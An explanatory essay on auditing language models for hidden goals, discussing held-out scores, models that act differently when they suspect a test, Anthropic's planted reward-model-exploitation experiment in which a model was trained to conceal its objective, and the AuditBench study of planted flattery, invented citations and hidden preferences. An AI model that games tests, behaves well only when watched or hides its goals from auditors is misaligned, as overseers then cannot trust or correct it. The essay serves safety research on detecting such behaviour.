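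An auditor can't use a held-out score to detect a model that behaves well during training in order to protect a bad goal. Suppose the auditor records 1,000 training episodes from such a model, fits a reward to 800 of them, and predicts the model's behaviour in the other 200. A reward for good behaviour would score almost perfectly, because the model behaves well in all 1,000. The bad goal would affect the model's actions only after training, and the auditor has no data from then.

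Some evidence suggests that recent models respond to signs of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating. The model took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

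An auditor who always included the sentence could predict "no shortcut" and be right on 93% of held-out runs. Without the sentence, the same prediction would be right only 66% of the time.

The model could have treated the sentence as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome, which wouldn't be deception. Even then, the 93% score would be a poor guide to the model's behaviour without the sentence. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

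Auditors can't always identify the episodes in which a model suspects a test, so they can't simply remove them all. OpenAI examined models' written reasoning after reinforcement learning aimed at improving their capabilities. In some scenarios, the reasoning about tests and rewards was so elaborate that the researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in a test or in training. A model can also recognise a test but misjudge what the testers want. For instance, it might realise that they are checking its alignment but wrongly conclude that they will reward it for following every instruction.

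### Planted goals as an answer key

The best reply to these objections is to test the method on systems whose goals researchers already know. If IRL, or any other auditing method, keeps finding goals that researchers have planted, that is a reason to trust it on a system whose goal nobody knows. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) justifies planting bad behaviour, rather than studying cases that arise naturally, on the grounds that the truth about natural cases is often unknown and other factors are hard to control.

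The best-known experiment of this kind is reported in Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published in 2025. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents that described these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They also trained it never to admit why it did so.

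The researchers used the other five errors to check what the model had learned. The model exploited those too, along with new errors introduced only during testing. The errors had nothing in common except that the model believed reward models scored them highly, so the researchers concluded that its objective was to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models.

They then gave the model to four teams who didn't know how it had been trained. After a period of open investigation, the teams received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four succeeded without IRL, one of them after 90 minutes of work by a single researcher. They searched the training data, used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious concepts in the network's internal activity, and prompted the model in ways that got around its training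 to keep the secret. The key step was finding the small set of documents about reward models' errors. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and one model, especially since a real system's training data might not contain a few documents that explain everything. A simple search for text about unintended AI behaviour worked as well as the sparse autoencoders for finding the documents. Given an empty prompt, the model wrote about reward models' errors in 2.4% of its outputs. The researchers attribute this to how they trained it, and would expect a rate close to zero if the documents had been part of its original training data.

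The sparse autoencoders were more useful for finding the cause of a particular action. When the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe, searching the training data for similar text turned up only recipes. But features related to reward models' errors were active while the model wrote the recipe, and turning them on and off showed that they helped cause it to add the chocolate. This kind of evidence doesn't depend on predicting behaviour.

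In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, and used two methods of training the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model with different sets of tools and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any of them was correct.

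Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour:

| How researchers trained the model | Average success rate across tools |
|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour, weaker training against confession | 51.3% |
| Conversations showing the behaviour, stronger training against confession | 22.2% |

The best tool generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, it raised success from 40.2% with ordinary conversation alone to 86.6%. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools made results worse. A developer who had calibrated a tool only on the easiest models would have been far too confident in it.

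None of the tools used IRL, so nobody knows how well it would do on these models. Many of the planted behaviours are also habits rather than goals, such as becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Finding such a habit would show that a method can detect a pattern, but not that it can identify a model's goal.

### From planted goals to unplanned ones

Calibration works only if the test models actually have their planted behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria set in advance. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour more than half the time on prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the confidence interval for its increase over the original Qwen3-14B had to be above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 passed. A method that found nothing in the other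 six might be right but would be scored as wrong.

Planted goals also have to resemble unplanned ones in ways that matter to the method. Researchers usually plant a goal with brief, narrow training, which leaves a recognisable trace in the network's activity. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerged more gradually. *How to train your model organism* (2026) notes that interpretability results from such models depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them, and proposes checking that the network's activity still looks natural.

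IRL on language models is easier when researchers have planted the goal. The methods compare a tuned model with its reference model, and a planted goal may account for most of the difference. A commercial model differs from its reference model in many ways, including its tone, its formatting and what it refuses to do. An unplanned goal might account for very little of that difference, so a method could find every planted goal and still miss an unplanned one.

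Researchers can also plant only goals they have thought of, and these tend to be easy to describe in a sentence. An unplanned goal might combine several aims that no word covers, or the system might pursue it only in rare circumstances. A capable model might also hide an unplanned goal better than models trained with current methods hide planted ones.

Calibrating a method also requires models without a hidden goal, because IRL returns a reward for any system. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal, and a method flags 90% of those models and 30% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 90 correctly and 270 wrongly, so only a quarter of the flagged models would have a hidden goal. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark's success rates don't show how often a method wrongly flags a model. The original Llama model would be an imperfect control, because it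 may have odd behaviours that nobody planted.

If these conditions hold, success on planted goals provides evidence about IRL that a held-out score can't. For example, it could show that the method usually picks the right goal out of several that predict the test data equally well. The evidence is stronger if the method works across many ways of planting goals, including ones its designers didn't use while developing it.

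### Making the test stricter

A held-out score measures how accurately a fitted goal, together with a behavioural model and assumptions about the system's beliefs, predicts behaviour in the conditions tested. An auditor can make the test more demanding by holding out whole kinds of situation in which rival explanations predict different behaviour, rather than a random fifth of the data.

Anthropic's researchers did this when they kept five errors out of the final stage of training. The table compares two explanations of their model's behaviour.

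| Test | If the model has 47 separate habits | If it wants high scores from reward models |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts involving the 47 trained errors | Exploits the errors | Exploits the errors |
| Prompts involving the five errors kept back | Doesn't exploit them | Exploits them |
| New errors introduced during testing | Doesn't exploit them | Exploits them |

A random split would have produced only tests of the first kind, and both explanations would have scored well. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* uses a similar test for sycophancy. It trains a model on conversations in which users give correct answers and the model confirms them, then checks whether the model also confirms wrong answers, the only case in which "confirm what is true" and "agree with the user" predict different responses.

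A strict test would therefore start with a list of explanations that fit the existing data, including one in which the system imitates behaviour without pursuing a goal. Before running the system, the auditor would record what each explanation predicts in the new situations. If two explanations predict the same behaviour, the auditor would not count the result as evidence for one over the other. The auditor could also make sure that the system knows the relevant facts. If the medical AI first learned how well each treatment works alongside the new drug, a surprising choice would be better evidence about its goal, because it would be less likely to result from a mistaken belief.

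The hard part is thinking of the right situations to test. In one AuditBench behaviour, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. The conclusion that this model is unbiased would get a perfect score on a test set without any Anthropic researchers. The investigator rarely found the behaviour through ordinary conversation. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of conversations, some of the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic, which suggested what to test next. With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

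Some situations are too dangerous to include in a test. An auditor can't give a system real, unsupervised control of a power grid to see what it does. They can simulate one, but a capable system may recognise the simulation.
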